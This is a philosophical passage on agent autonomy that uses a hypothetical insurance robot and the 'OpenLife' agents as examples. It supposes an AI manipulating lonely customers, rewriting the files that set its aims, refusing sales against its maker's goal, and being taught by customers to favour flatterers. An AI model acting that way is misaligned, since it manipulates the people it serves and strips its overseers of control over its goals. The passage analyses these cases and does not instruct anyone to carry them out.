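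The insurance robot might likewise learn after deployment that lonely customers buy more if it asks about their grandchildren. The company did not choose this tactic, but it chose the goal that makes the tactic useful. The company's control over the goal would weaken only if experience could also change what the robot is trying to do. For instance, the robot might notice that many customers regret their purchases and begin to refuse unsuitable sales, even though this lowers its sales total. It would then be hard to predict the robot's behaviour from the company's original aim. The *OpenLife* agents had part of this ability to change goals, because they could rewrite the files that described their aims.

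Even when a maker gives up some control over an agent, someone else may take it. Customers could teach the robot to give discounts to anyone who flatters it, which would make it less dependent on the company but give it no more control of its own. Similarly, a teenager who leaves a strict home and joins a gang may just replace her parents' values with the gang's. She gains control if she can compare the two sets of values and reject what she finds no good reason to keep. A robot would have to do the same with what it learned from its makers and its customers.
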